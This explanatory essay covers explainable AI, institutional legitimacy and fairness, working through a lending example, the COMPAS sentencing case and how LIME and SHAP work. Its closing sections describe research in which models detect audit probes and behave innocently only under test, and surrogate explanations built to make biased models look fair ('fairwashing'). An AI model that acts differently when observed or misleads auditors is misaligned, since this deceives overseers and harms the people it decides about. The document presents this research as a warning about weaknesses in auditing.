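# Explainable AI and transparent algorithms: what they can do for institutional legitimacy and fairness

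## What an explanation is and what legitimacy requires

Explainable AI is a field of computer science that develops methods for showing people why a computer model produced a particular output. It deals mostly with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data instead of following rules a person wrote. Institutions use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a visa, a welfare payment or bail. *Beyond Transparency*, by the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, cites a 2020 survey in which 45 percent of 142 US federal agencies had experimented with machine learning.

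Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that their workings are secret or too complex for a person to follow even after disclosure. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, treats secrecy and complexity as different in law but similar in effect, since both hide the grounds of a decision from the people it affects. A court can end secrecy by ordering publication, but publishing the millions of parameters inside a neural network would do little to help a refused applicant understand the decision.

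People hope that an explained decision will be easier to accept and correct, and that an institution that explains its decisions will treat different groups alike. An explanation that serves one of these purposes well can be useless for the others.

Imagine a lender that scores every applicant with the same formula:

score = 2 × income (in thousands) − 30 × missed payments + 0.5 × months at current address

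The lender approves anyone who scores at least 60. One applicant has an income of 35, one missed payment and 24 months at her address. She scores 70 − 30 + 12 = 52, so the lender refuses her.

### Three amounts of disclosure

Transparency means disclosing information about a system, and the lender could disclose a little or a lot. It could say only that it uses a scoring program. Journalists and the public would then know there is something to ask about, but the applicant could do almost nothing with the information. Pamuk describes a real case in which the US State Department announced, in March 2025, that it was using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support of terrorist groups. Press reports counted 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The students saw no evidence against them, and the government did not explain what part the tool played, so outsiders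 could not check individual cases.

The lender could go further and disclose how the system works in general, including the formula, the data behind it and how often it errs. An auditor needs this information to test the system, and the loan officer needs it as a basis for overruling a score that looks wrong. Or the lender could explain the one decision by telling the applicant that she scored 52 and how the three terms produced that score. She and whoever hears her appeal need this explanation.

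With a formula this simple, general disclosure gives every applicant her own explanation, because she can do the calculation herself. Something similar happened in Australia, where the government used an algorithm to find supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The program spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it issued false debt notices to people with seasonal work. According to the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), campaigns that publicised the method allowed people to correct these mistakes without an explanation of their individual cases.

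That only works when people can apply the published method to themselves. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that, for opaque models, information about a system's goals, biases and performance lets people protest against the system as a whole but leaves single decisions hard to challenge. Pamuk also worries about who gains from technical disclosures, because ordinary people cannot read them without an interpreter, and the interpreters often work for the companies that built the system.

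### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

The lender's formula is an interpretable model, one simple enough that its own calculation can serve as the explanation. A points table like this one adds and subtracts fixed amounts. A decision tree, the other common kind, reaches an outcome through a series of yes-or-no questions about each case.

A black box offers nothing so readable, so its operators turn to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. There are several main kinds:

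- A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output; LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods.
- A surrogate is a simpler model that engineers train to imitate the black box, so that people can read the imitation instead.
- A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in a person's data for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017).
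- A language model can also write out reasons for its own answer in ordinary prose.

The refused applicant could receive several true explanations. An attribution would highlight the missed payment, which lowered her score by 30 points when she fell short by only 8. A counterfactual might be that the lender would have approved her with an income of 39, or that 40 months at her address would have been enough.

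Suppose that the missed payment is a clerical error and the applicant actually paid on time, so her correct score is 82. The attribution leads her to the mistake. If she follows the advice about income instead, she earns 4,000 more than she needed to, and the mistake stays in her file. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestation. Recourse means accepting a decision as correct and changing one's circumstances to get a different one next time. Contestation means challenging the decision as wrong in order to have it reversed. Huang and Grote find that counterfactuals suit recourse but are an inefficient tool for detecting errors in data. They suggest letting people test a limited number of what-if cases on the model. The applicant could then enter what she believes to be her record, see an approval, and work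 out that the lender's file must be different.

Pamuk objects to counterfactuals for a different reason. Someone has to choose which of the many true ones to give a person, and the recipient cannot see the basis for that choice. When the stakes are high, as when a child protection agency tells parents what to change to keep their child, the advice works much like an order.

All of this assumes that the explanation is faithful. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. If the lender's letter gave the applicant's short time with her employer as the reason, it would sound plausible but be false, because the formula does not include employment. She could find the error by reading the formula, but she could not do that with a black box, and a surrogate is not guaranteed to approximate the original model closely enough.

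Writers disagree about how much inaccuracy people should tolerate in an explanation. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) draws on Vredenburgh's work to argue that a somewhat inaccurate explanation can still be good enough, provided that the standard rises with the stakes. A commentary on European law, Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking*, counters that post-hoc explanations are too unreliable a basis for overturning unfair decisions, so a right to explanation is feasible only with interpretable models. The second position looks stronger for contesting decisions, because a simplified rule that holds for most applicants will tend to fail for unusual ones, who have more reason than most to appeal.

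Even a perfectly faithful explanation does not include a justification, a reason why the rule behind the decision is a good one. An applicant can learn from the explanation that a missed payment lowers her score by 30 points, but not why the figure is 30. Had it been 20, she would have scored 62 and got the loan. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that both law and computer science have concentrated on making models understandable, which may not help anyone judge whether the basis for a decision is defensible. To defend the 30 points, the lender would have to supply a justification, because no explanation method can extract one from the model.

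### Two kinds of legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy, which surveys can measure, is people's belief that an institution has the right to decide and that they should accept its decisions. An institution has normative legitimacy if it actually has that right, whatever people believe, and deciding whether it does takes argument.

Good performance secures neither. Abiri gives the example of social media, which let far more people publish and find an audience. Even so, the public came to question why a handful of companies should set the terms. People can ask the same question about an accurate scoring system.

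Most of what researchers know about perceived legitimacy comes from research on procedural justice, the study of what makes people regard a procedure as fair. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker began this work in the 1970s with experiments on simulated disputes. For *What is Procedural Justice?*, the psychologist Tom Tyler (1988) studied real encounters through interviews with 652 people who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. People judge a procedure partly by how the authority decides, which includes whether they had a chance to tell their side (voice) and whether the decision-maker was neutral and applied the same rules to everyone. They also judge it by whether the authority treats them with respect and seems to have trustworthy motives. Tyler uses the same division between decision-making and treatment in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*.

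The effects are large, and they occur even among people who lose. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews three decades of evidence, including a New Jersey programme from the 1980s that offered arbitration hearings for small car-accident claims. Officials hoped the programme would save court time, but the share of cases settled privately fell from 92 to 45 percent because people wanted the hearing. They rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or keeping costs down. In a study of federal court arbitration, litigants' willingness to accept an award depended more on how fair they thought the procedure was than on the size of the award (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20). These field findings are correlational, but laboratory experiments support the same conclusion.

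An explanation mostly provides evidence of neutrality, because an applicant who sees the formula can see that the lender applies it to everyone. A letter that arrives after the decision doesn't give her a voice, since she has no chance to say anything beforehand. Neutrality may not be the most important factor, either. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* finds that the strongest source of courts' legitimacy is the impression that judges are trustworthy and concerned about people, ahead of voice and impartiality. A points table seems unlikely to give that impression. However, these findings come from encounters with human officials, and experiments would need to test whether they carry over to algorithms.

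MacCoun also describes the uncomfortable side of the research. A judge wanted a plaintiff to agree to a settlement that the lawyers had worked out without her, but her lawyer warned that she wanted her day in court. So the judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom, sat her in the witness chair and listened to her story. She then agreed to the settlement, though nothing about it had changed. An institution could use explanations in the same way, to keep people from objecting, so a finding that explanations increase acceptance doesn't show whether the decisions deserved it.

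### Why an institution might owe people reasons

One argument about normative legitimacy is that a government owes people reasons they can examine and reject, because it enforces its decisions on people who cannot opt out and, in a democracy, does so in their name. The philosopher Seth Lazar has applied this argument to AI. According to Buijsman, Lazar holds that even a system with the best possible outcomes would lack democratic legitimacy if people could not check the power behind it.

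Pamuk accepts the argument and concludes that the reason a person got a particular result is often the least important thing for officials to explain. Officials should have to defend what they told the system to aim for, how well it achieves that, and who gains and loses from it across society. Huang and Grote mention a well-known case in which designers used the cost of patients' care to measure how much care they needed, even though someone can be very ill and have cost very little. An attribution for a single patient could be entirely faithful and still not reveal that mistake.

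Vredenburgh starts from the individual instead. One of her first examples is Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher in Washington, D.C., whose colleagues lost their jobs partly because of a scoring model that nobody could explain to them. Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. It must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives would, without imposing too great a burden.

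The interest she has in mind is informed self-advocacy, the ability to act on one's own behalf within an institution. People need to be able to influence the rules, plan their conduct around them, and hold decision-makers to account when something goes wrong. They can do none of this if they have to guess what the rules are. The interest is weighty in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, among which she includes private ones that distribute important goods such as credit.

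On this account, people are owed a fairly modest explanation, which covers the relevant rules in broad terms, the reasons for them, and general knowledge about what leads to good outcomes in the world. Such knowledge differs from a counterfactual about the model. Staying at the same address for another 16 months would get the refused applicant approved, but it would not make her any better at repaying loans. Vredenburgh also wants institutions to provide free experts, because most people cannot use an explanation without help. She cites Indiana, where people whose benefits stopped under an automated system received notices reading "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to call. She does not think a rough explanation always suffices. The right she defends forbids high-stakes procedures that hand out harms or entitlements without giving people any chance to understand how to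 comply.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) make the most direct case against such a right. They argue that in most cases it is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of getting what its defenders want. They say an institution can instead test the system for errors and compare results across groups to detect discrimination. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to justify a right.

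Vredenburgh's answer depends on what people can do with evidence alone. Kyle Behm applied for a string of low-skill jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants, without such a father, would not have known that the score mattered, because nobody had told them why the employer thought the test was relevant. This also weakens the claim that such cases are rare. People who never learn the reason for a decision rarely discover that it was a bad one, so the known cases are probably an undercount.

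Buijsman adds that testing the model is not enough even for someone who cares only about results, because people use the model's output to make the decision. In an experiment with 181 professional recruiters, those helped by a model with 85 percent accuracy chose worse than those helped by one with 75 percent accuracy, apparently because they stopped paying attention. But Buijsman concedes that in most studies, the attributions and counterfactuals now available have done little to improve people's decisions. Buijsman therefore concludes only that institutions should avoid letting opaque models largely replace human judgment, and should make sure a person can explain the final decision.

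The objection does succeed against a right that covers every decision. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that where the criteria for a good decision are open-ended, demanding full explanations makes the decisions worse, so self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation. They still think that legality, fairness or trust can require an explanation in particular cases. When a lender applies a fixed formula and a cut-off, the criteria are hardly open-ended, so the applicant has a strong claim to an explanation.

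### Fairness between groups

Suppose that 100 long-settled residents and 100 recent immigrants apply to the lender, and it approves 60 of the first group and 42 of the second. The immigrants' approval rate is 70 percent of the residents' rate. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb for hiring that treats a ratio of 80 percent or less as evidence of discrimination, and the lender's ratio would count as such evidence by that standard. The points for months at the current address may be part of the cause. Recent immigrants have had less time to collect them, so the input can act as a proxy for immigration status even though the formula doesn't include it.

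Even if all 58 immigrants whom the lender refused received complete and faithful explanations, none of the letters would reveal the gap, because it appears only when outcomes are compared across groups. Vredenburgh notes that US discrimination law works from statistical patterns for this reason, and requires employers to justify themselves once a troubling pattern appears. Buijsman reports the philosopher Maya Krishnan's point that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify a bias, even when the model is a black box.

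Someone still has to compare how decisions treat different groups. Edwards and Veale, in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to explanation becomes an empty formality because it leaves individuals to challenge bad decisions, and few of them have ever used the information rights they already hold. A refused loan applicant also sees only their own file, so they can't make the comparison. An auditor could, but would need thousands of files and a record of which group each person belongs to, which the lender may never have collected.

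## COMPAS: a secret risk score in criminal sentencing

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, now called equivant, sells it to courts, jails and probation departments in the United States. In 2016 a single defendant challenged COMPAS, as did journalists who compared thousands of scores across racial groups.

The defendant's challenge led to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges: fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ordered a background report, which included a COMPAS assessment based on Loomis's criminal file and an interview. On scales of one to ten, the assessment rated him as a high risk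 for misconduct before trial, reoffending and violent reoffending.

The background report warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone went to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited them anyway, and the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

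Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his due process right to check the accuracy of the information behind his sentence. He also argued that a score based on group statistics denied him an individualized sentence, and that the program should not have taken his sex into account. Loomis believed that the program treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared him with other men.

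The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis had seen the same assessment as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have corrected any wrong answers. The court accepted that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and that judges could tailor a sentence by weighing the score with other factors. It also relied on the trial judge's later statement that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS.

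Being able to check the answers helped Loomis only a little. The assessment listed 12 earlier arrests, and he could have objected if the true number was 2. But he could not argue that the program gave arrests too much weight, because he did not know how much weight it gave them. The refused loan applicant would be in the same position if the lender showed her the missed payment on her file but kept the 30-point penalty secret.

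### Warnings in place of disclosure

The court did not order Northpointe to reveal the formula. Instead it required every background report with a COMPAS score to carry a written warning, which tells the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how the program weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
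- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study of how well it works in Wisconsin;
- the developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to send someone to prison or how long a sentence should be. Judges may consider a score when deciding whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, but it cannot be the deciding factor. They must also name other factors that independently support the sentence.

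A judge can follow those rules, but it is hard to see how one could act on most of the warnings. Suppose a black defendant scores 8. Given the third warning, 8 may be too high, but the judge has no way to tell whether the right score is 7 or 5. Lowering the score because the defendant is black would also make race a factor in the sentence, which due process forbids. Nor can the judge carry out the missing Wisconsin study. In practice, the judge can either ignore the score or take it roughly at face value, as judges could before the warnings existed.

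*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, who points out that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the Supreme Court justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief, which Abrahamson called a mistake. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

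Secrecy also makes it hard to know what the score adds. The trial judge said the score reinforced the impression given by Loomis's record. But according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the scores depend largely on criminal history. If so, the judge may have counted the same record twice. In later attempts to reconstruct the program, the link to criminal history was surprisingly weak. If that is correct, the score reflected something else that the judge could not identify.

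### Two measures of fairness

Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published a test of COMPAS. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used Florida's open-records law to get two years of scores from Broward County. They matched the scores with court records to see who was arrested for a new crime within two years. They then compared error rates among 7,214 defendants, counting any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

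| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share flagged among people who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share not flagged among people who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: share who reoffended among people flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the program was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, citing the kind of evidence in the third row. Outside researchers also concluded, in a rejoinder titled *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, that the journalists had failed to show racial bias. ProPublica answered that the program might look fair to the judges who used it, but looked very different to defendants it wrongly classed as future criminals.

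Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the measures are tied together by an equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends. FPR, FNR and PPV are the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value, as in the table.

Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, half reoffend, so p is 0.5. The program correctly flags 60 percent of those 500 people, or 300. Since only 60 percent of its flags are correct, it flags 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 are among the 500 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 0.40.

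In the second group, 300 people reoffend, so p is 0.3. The program correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 120 others. Since 700 people in this group do not reoffend, the false positive rate is 0.17. The program is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's measure, yet someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

The developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.17 and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the program would then miss 74 percent of that group's reoffenders. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or if the program never flags anyone wrongly. In the Broward data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides.

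Even if the formula had been published, someone would still have had to decide which measure mattered more. The answer depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova shows that if they get longer sentences, people who would not have reoffended are punished more, on average, in the group with the higher false positive rate. ProPublica's measure therefore seems more important for sentencing. It matters less where a flag leads to extra help, such as a place on a treatment programme.

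The reoffending rates count arrests, so a group that the police watch more closely can appear to reoffend more often. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that ProPublica had mistakenly included too large a share of reoffenders in its sample, and that the overall reoffending rate should have been 36.2 percent instead of 45.1 percent. Correcting the error lowers the positive predictive values but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap in those rates remains.

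### What outsiders could not establish

Everyone in this dispute worked from scores, arrests and race, without the formula. Those data were enough to measure the gap in error rates, but not to find out what caused it.

ProPublica fitted a statistical model to the COMPAS scores and reported that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar ages, criminal histories and later offending. This model was in effect a surrogate, an imitation of the black box. Rudin (2018) objects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a surrogate can predict the scores well and still calculate them differently from the original. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so ProPublica's model may use race to reproduce something that COMPAS calculates from age.

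Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct how COMPAS calculates its scores. Northpointe's guide gives the violence score as a weighted sum in which each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. If that were true, the lowest scores at each age should fall on a straight line. In the Broward data, they followed a bent line for both the violence and general reoffending scores. The lowest general reoffending scores fell more than twice as fast with each year of age below 33 as above 50. After the researchers subtracted this age effect, the rest of the score did not appear to depend strongly on race.

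Their result rests on assumptions that only Northpointe could check, but it weakens ProPublica's claim. ProPublica had sorted defendants into only three age bands, so differences in age within a band could have looked like an effect of race. Northpointe replied that the equation in its guide was an informal description for practitioners, who have to interpret the scores. Researchers have since used the same Broward records to test post-hoc explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP.

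### Simple models that match COMPAS

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that when the stakes are high, institutions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can be sure which people those are. A judge also needs to know what a score already includes before weighing other factors alongside it. According to Rudin, COMPAS scores do not include the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know that.

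The usual objection is that simple models predict less well. Rudin calls this a myth for data such as ages and arrest counts, where each input already means something. Her evidence includes CORELS, a program she helped develop that searches for the best short list of rules. It adds up the share of wrong predictions and a small penalty for each rule, then finds the list with the lowest total. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), the penalty was 0.005, so a rule had to cut errors by at least half a percentage point to earn its place. A typical result for the Broward data was:

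1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

Lists like this were about as accurate as COMPAS when tested on people whose records CORELS had not used to build the rules. With 12 earlier arrests, Loomis would almost certainly have met the third rule. The prediction would still have been unfavourable, but he could have seen that it came from his record and disputed how relevant those offences still were.

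Other researchers got similar results. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that Dressel and Farid built a model with seven inputs that was right 66.6 percent of the time, against 65.4 percent for COMPAS. A version with only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. When *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the comparison, COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a simple statistical model and 64 percent for volunteers who got feedback on their answers.

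None of these figures is impressive. At the corrected reoffending rate of 36.2 percent, someone who predicted that nobody would reoffend would be right about 64 percent of the time. That prediction would be useless for telling defendants apart, but it shows that matching COMPAS's accuracy is not much of an achievement.

equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* makes three objections to Dressel and Farid. It says that they wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when the risk score has six and most of the questionnaire is about a person's needs. It suspects that they tested the two-input model on the same data they had used to build it, which would flatter the result. And it takes the equal accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS works.

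The correction about inputs also affects Rudin's argument about typing errors. She calculates that if clerks mistyped 1 percent of answers, over half of all questionnaires would contain an error, because each has more than 130 questions. But Rudin and colleagues later acknowledged that the violence score uses at most 26 of those questions. At the same error rate, about 23 percent of people would have a mistake among those answers, which is still a lot when liberty is at stake. The objection about testing does not apply to the CORELS comparison, although rules that work in one Florida county may not work elsewhere. Equal accuracy may show that COMPAS works, but it gives a court no reason to prefer a secret formula to a public one.

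The company's remaining defence is commercial. Developing COMPAS took years of research, and a competitor could copy a published formula. Rudin and colleagues accept that this would normally justify protection, but argue that courts don't need the incentive here because academics already produce equally good models for free. Northpointe also said that every agency using COMPAS had full access to its scoring process, and by 2020 it was seeking a patent that would make the model public. Access for the agency had not helped Loomis. (A conflict between trade secrets and explanations has also reached the European Union's highest court.)

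Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require sellers to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is. The case for the ban is unusually strong with COMPAS, because it is a black box due to secrecy rather than complexity. Judging by its documentation, the formula would be fairly easy to follow if the company released it, so disclosure would make COMPAS more transparent than any post-hoc explanation could.

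An interpretable model can still be unfair. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. The first CORELS rule flags every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no criminal record. Many people would object to that, and Loomis objected to the use of sex in his case. If the rule had been published, both sides would at least have known what they were disputing.

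### Risk scores in 2025 and 2026

When the Wisconsin court ruled, states including Kentucky and Ohio already had laws providing for risk assessments at sentencing, while others left their use to judges' discretion. The tools are still used, both in and outside courtrooms. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study, evaluates the program at a New Mexico jail, where the concern is managing inmates rather than setting sentences.

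Virginia has been cautious about expanding the role of risk assessment tools. In January 2025 a state Senate committee voted 8 to 6 to drop a bill that would have required a risk assessment before bail, according to *Admission to bail; risk assessment* (2025), a page from VPAP, a group that tracks the state's politics. A few months later the Virginia General Assembly enacted a law on algorithmic tools in criminal justice, covering decisions from bail to parole. It requires a human decision-maker to be involved and lets people challenge a tool's output in any way existing law permits.

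The requirement is easy to meet. Another version of the bill in the Virginia General Assembly would have barred decisions made "solely on the basis" of a tool's recommendation, but the enacted text does not include those words. Loomis's sentence would have satisfied either version, because a judge imposed it and gave other reasons. The law also does not require anyone to disclose a tool's formula, so a defendant in Virginia can object to a secret score and still lack the information to show that it is wrong.

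## LIME and SHAP: an experiment in hiding a biased model

Some models, unlike COMPAS, are too complex for publishing them to help. Institutions that use such models tend to rely on post-hoc explanations such as LIME and SHAP. Both methods send inputs to a model and record the outputs, so an outsider can use them without seeing inside the model. But relying only on inputs and outputs also gives a dishonest company a way to control what the outsider finds.

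### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* The idea is that a complicated model may behave simply around any single case, much as a winding road is nearly straight over a few metres. To explain the refused loan applicant's score, LIME would:

1. create thousands of artificial applicants by making random changes to her data (one might have an income of 31, 1.7 missed payments and −6 months at her address);
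2. send each of them to the lender's model and record the score;
3. give more weight to the ones who resemble her most;
4. fit a weighted sum of the inputs to those scores, and report its weights as the explanation.

In the last step, LIME searches for the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ closeness(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + complexity(g)

Here f is the lender's model and z is each artificial applicant in turn. The complexity term keeps the explanation short, for instance by limiting it to ten inputs.

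The lender's formula is already a weighted sum, so LIME would recover its weights of 2, −30 and 0.5. With a black box, the weights only approximate how the model treats people similar to the applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on interpretable models, where they knew which inputs mattered, and it found more than 90 percent of those inputs.

### How SHAP works

Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP takes the gap between one person's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 40, 0.2 missed payments and 60 months at the current address. The average score is then 80 − 6 + 30 = 104, and the refused applicant scored 52.

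Someone who knew nothing about her would guess 104. Learning her income lowers the guess to 94, learning about the missed payment lowers it to 70, and learning how long she has lived at her address brings it to 52. The contributions are:

- income: 2 × (35 − 40) = −10
- missed payments: −30 × (1 − 0.2) = −24
- months at current address: 0.5 × (24 − 60) = −18

They sum to −52, which is 52 − 104.

The order of the three facts makes no difference here, but in most complex models it does. Suppose that the lender took another 12 points from anyone with both a missed payment and less than three years at the same address, and that SHAP compared the applicant with someone who had neither. Whichever fact came second would trigger the penalty and take all the blame. SHAP therefore averages over every possible order, which assigns 6 of the 12 points to each fact. The general formula for the contribution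 of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are n inputs, and S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S are fixed at the applicant's values and the others vary as they do among other people. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

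The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other attribution of this additive kind meets three conditions they considered desirable. One is that the contributions add up to the full gap. Another is that an input's contribution never shrinks when the model changes to rely on it more.

The number of sets doubles with every extra input, so 20 inputs give more than a million. Software therefore usually estimates the contributions from a sample. It fills in the inputs missing from a set with values from other people, so SHAP also runs the model on artificial applicants with one person's income and another's address history.

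The contributions are easy to misread, even with a formula as simple as the lender's. Income made the smallest contribution, yet an average income would have been enough to raise the applicant's score to 62 and get her the loan. The contributions also depend on the comparison group. If the lender compared her with recent arrivals who averaged 12 months at their address, her 24 months would contribute +6 instead of −18.

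### A model that behaves well only under test

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants to use a biased model but must let customers and regulators query it. They noticed that the artificial cases LIME and SHAP generate can reveal that the model is being tested. An artificial applicant might have 1.7 missed payments, which is impossible for a real one, and even more plausible combinations tend to look different from real records.

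So they built a model out of three parts: a biased rule, an innocent rule and a detector. To train the detector, they altered real records in the way LIME or SHAP would, and had an ordinary machine learning program learn to tell the altered copies from the originals. The finished model works like this:

- if the case looks real, apply the biased rule;
- if the case looks artificial, apply the innocent rule.

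Real people get biased decisions. LIME and SHAP draw most of their evidence from artificial people, so they end up describing the innocent rule.

Slack and colleagues tried this on three datasets. With the COMPAS records from Florida, the biased rule rated every African American defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk. In data on crime in US communities, the rule used only racial composition, and in German data on borrowers it used only gender. The innocent rules used a decoy input instead. For the first two datasets this was a made-up input with no connection to race, and for the German data it was an existing one, the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack kept race or gender from ranking first in the explanation.

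| Data | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 defendants) | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 communities) | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit (1,000 borrowers) | 91% | 85% | not tried |

In one COMPAS case, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack and 0 afterwards, while the decoy's weight went from 0 to 0.42. Race and gender could still appear second or third in LIME's explanations, but only about as often as inputs the model didn't use.

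SHAP was somewhat harder to fool because its contributions must add up to the full gap, which tends to spread them over several inputs. In the version built to defeat SHAP, the detector also misclassified some real people as artificial, so the disguised model matched the biased rule in 91 percent of COMPAS cases, 80 percent of German cases and 75 percent of the community cases. The version that defeated LIME matched the biased rule every time.

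Slack and colleagues built all these models themselves, so their results show what a dishonest company could do but not whether any company does it. Their biased rules were far cruder than any a company would risk using. Even so, the experiment shows that a clean LIME or SHAP explanation does not prove that a model is free of discrimination.

### Fairwashing

A company can also leave its biased model alone and pick a flattering explanation for it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave this practice its name, which covers any attempt to create a false impression that a model is fair. They adapted CORELS, the program that produced the short rule lists for the COMPAS data, to search for surrogates that imitate a black box but look fairer than it is. The adapted program minimises:

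(1 − β) × share of mismatches + β × gap between groups + λ × number of rules

The gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. Raising β puts more weight on keeping the gap small and less on accurate imitation.

One black box predicted from US census data whether people earned more than $50,000. The rates at which it predicted this for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. The best surrogate agreed with it on 91 percent of people but had a gap of only 6 points, and gender fell from the second most important input in the black box to the last in the surrogate. For a model of reoffending trained on ProPublica's data, the racial gap shrank from 17 points to 8, but the surrogate disagreed with the black box about one person in four, so an auditor who checked how often they agreed would have good grounds to reject that explanation.

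Misleading a single person was much easier. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the census model had placed in the lower income group, in parts of the data where it treated men and women unequally. For every one of them, the program found a rule list that gave her the same result as the black box and showed no gap between men and women with similar data. The list had to match the black box only on her case, so the program had many possible lists to choose from.

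In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that fairwashed surrogates could also justify unfair decisions about new people, and that they also worked for other black-box models. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), publishing a model's predictions does not prevent fairwashing as long as auditors rely on post-hoc explanations and don't inspect the model. The same review describes a 2025 attack in which a company has LIME generate different artificial cases for auditors than for the people affected, so the two groups get different explanations of the same model.

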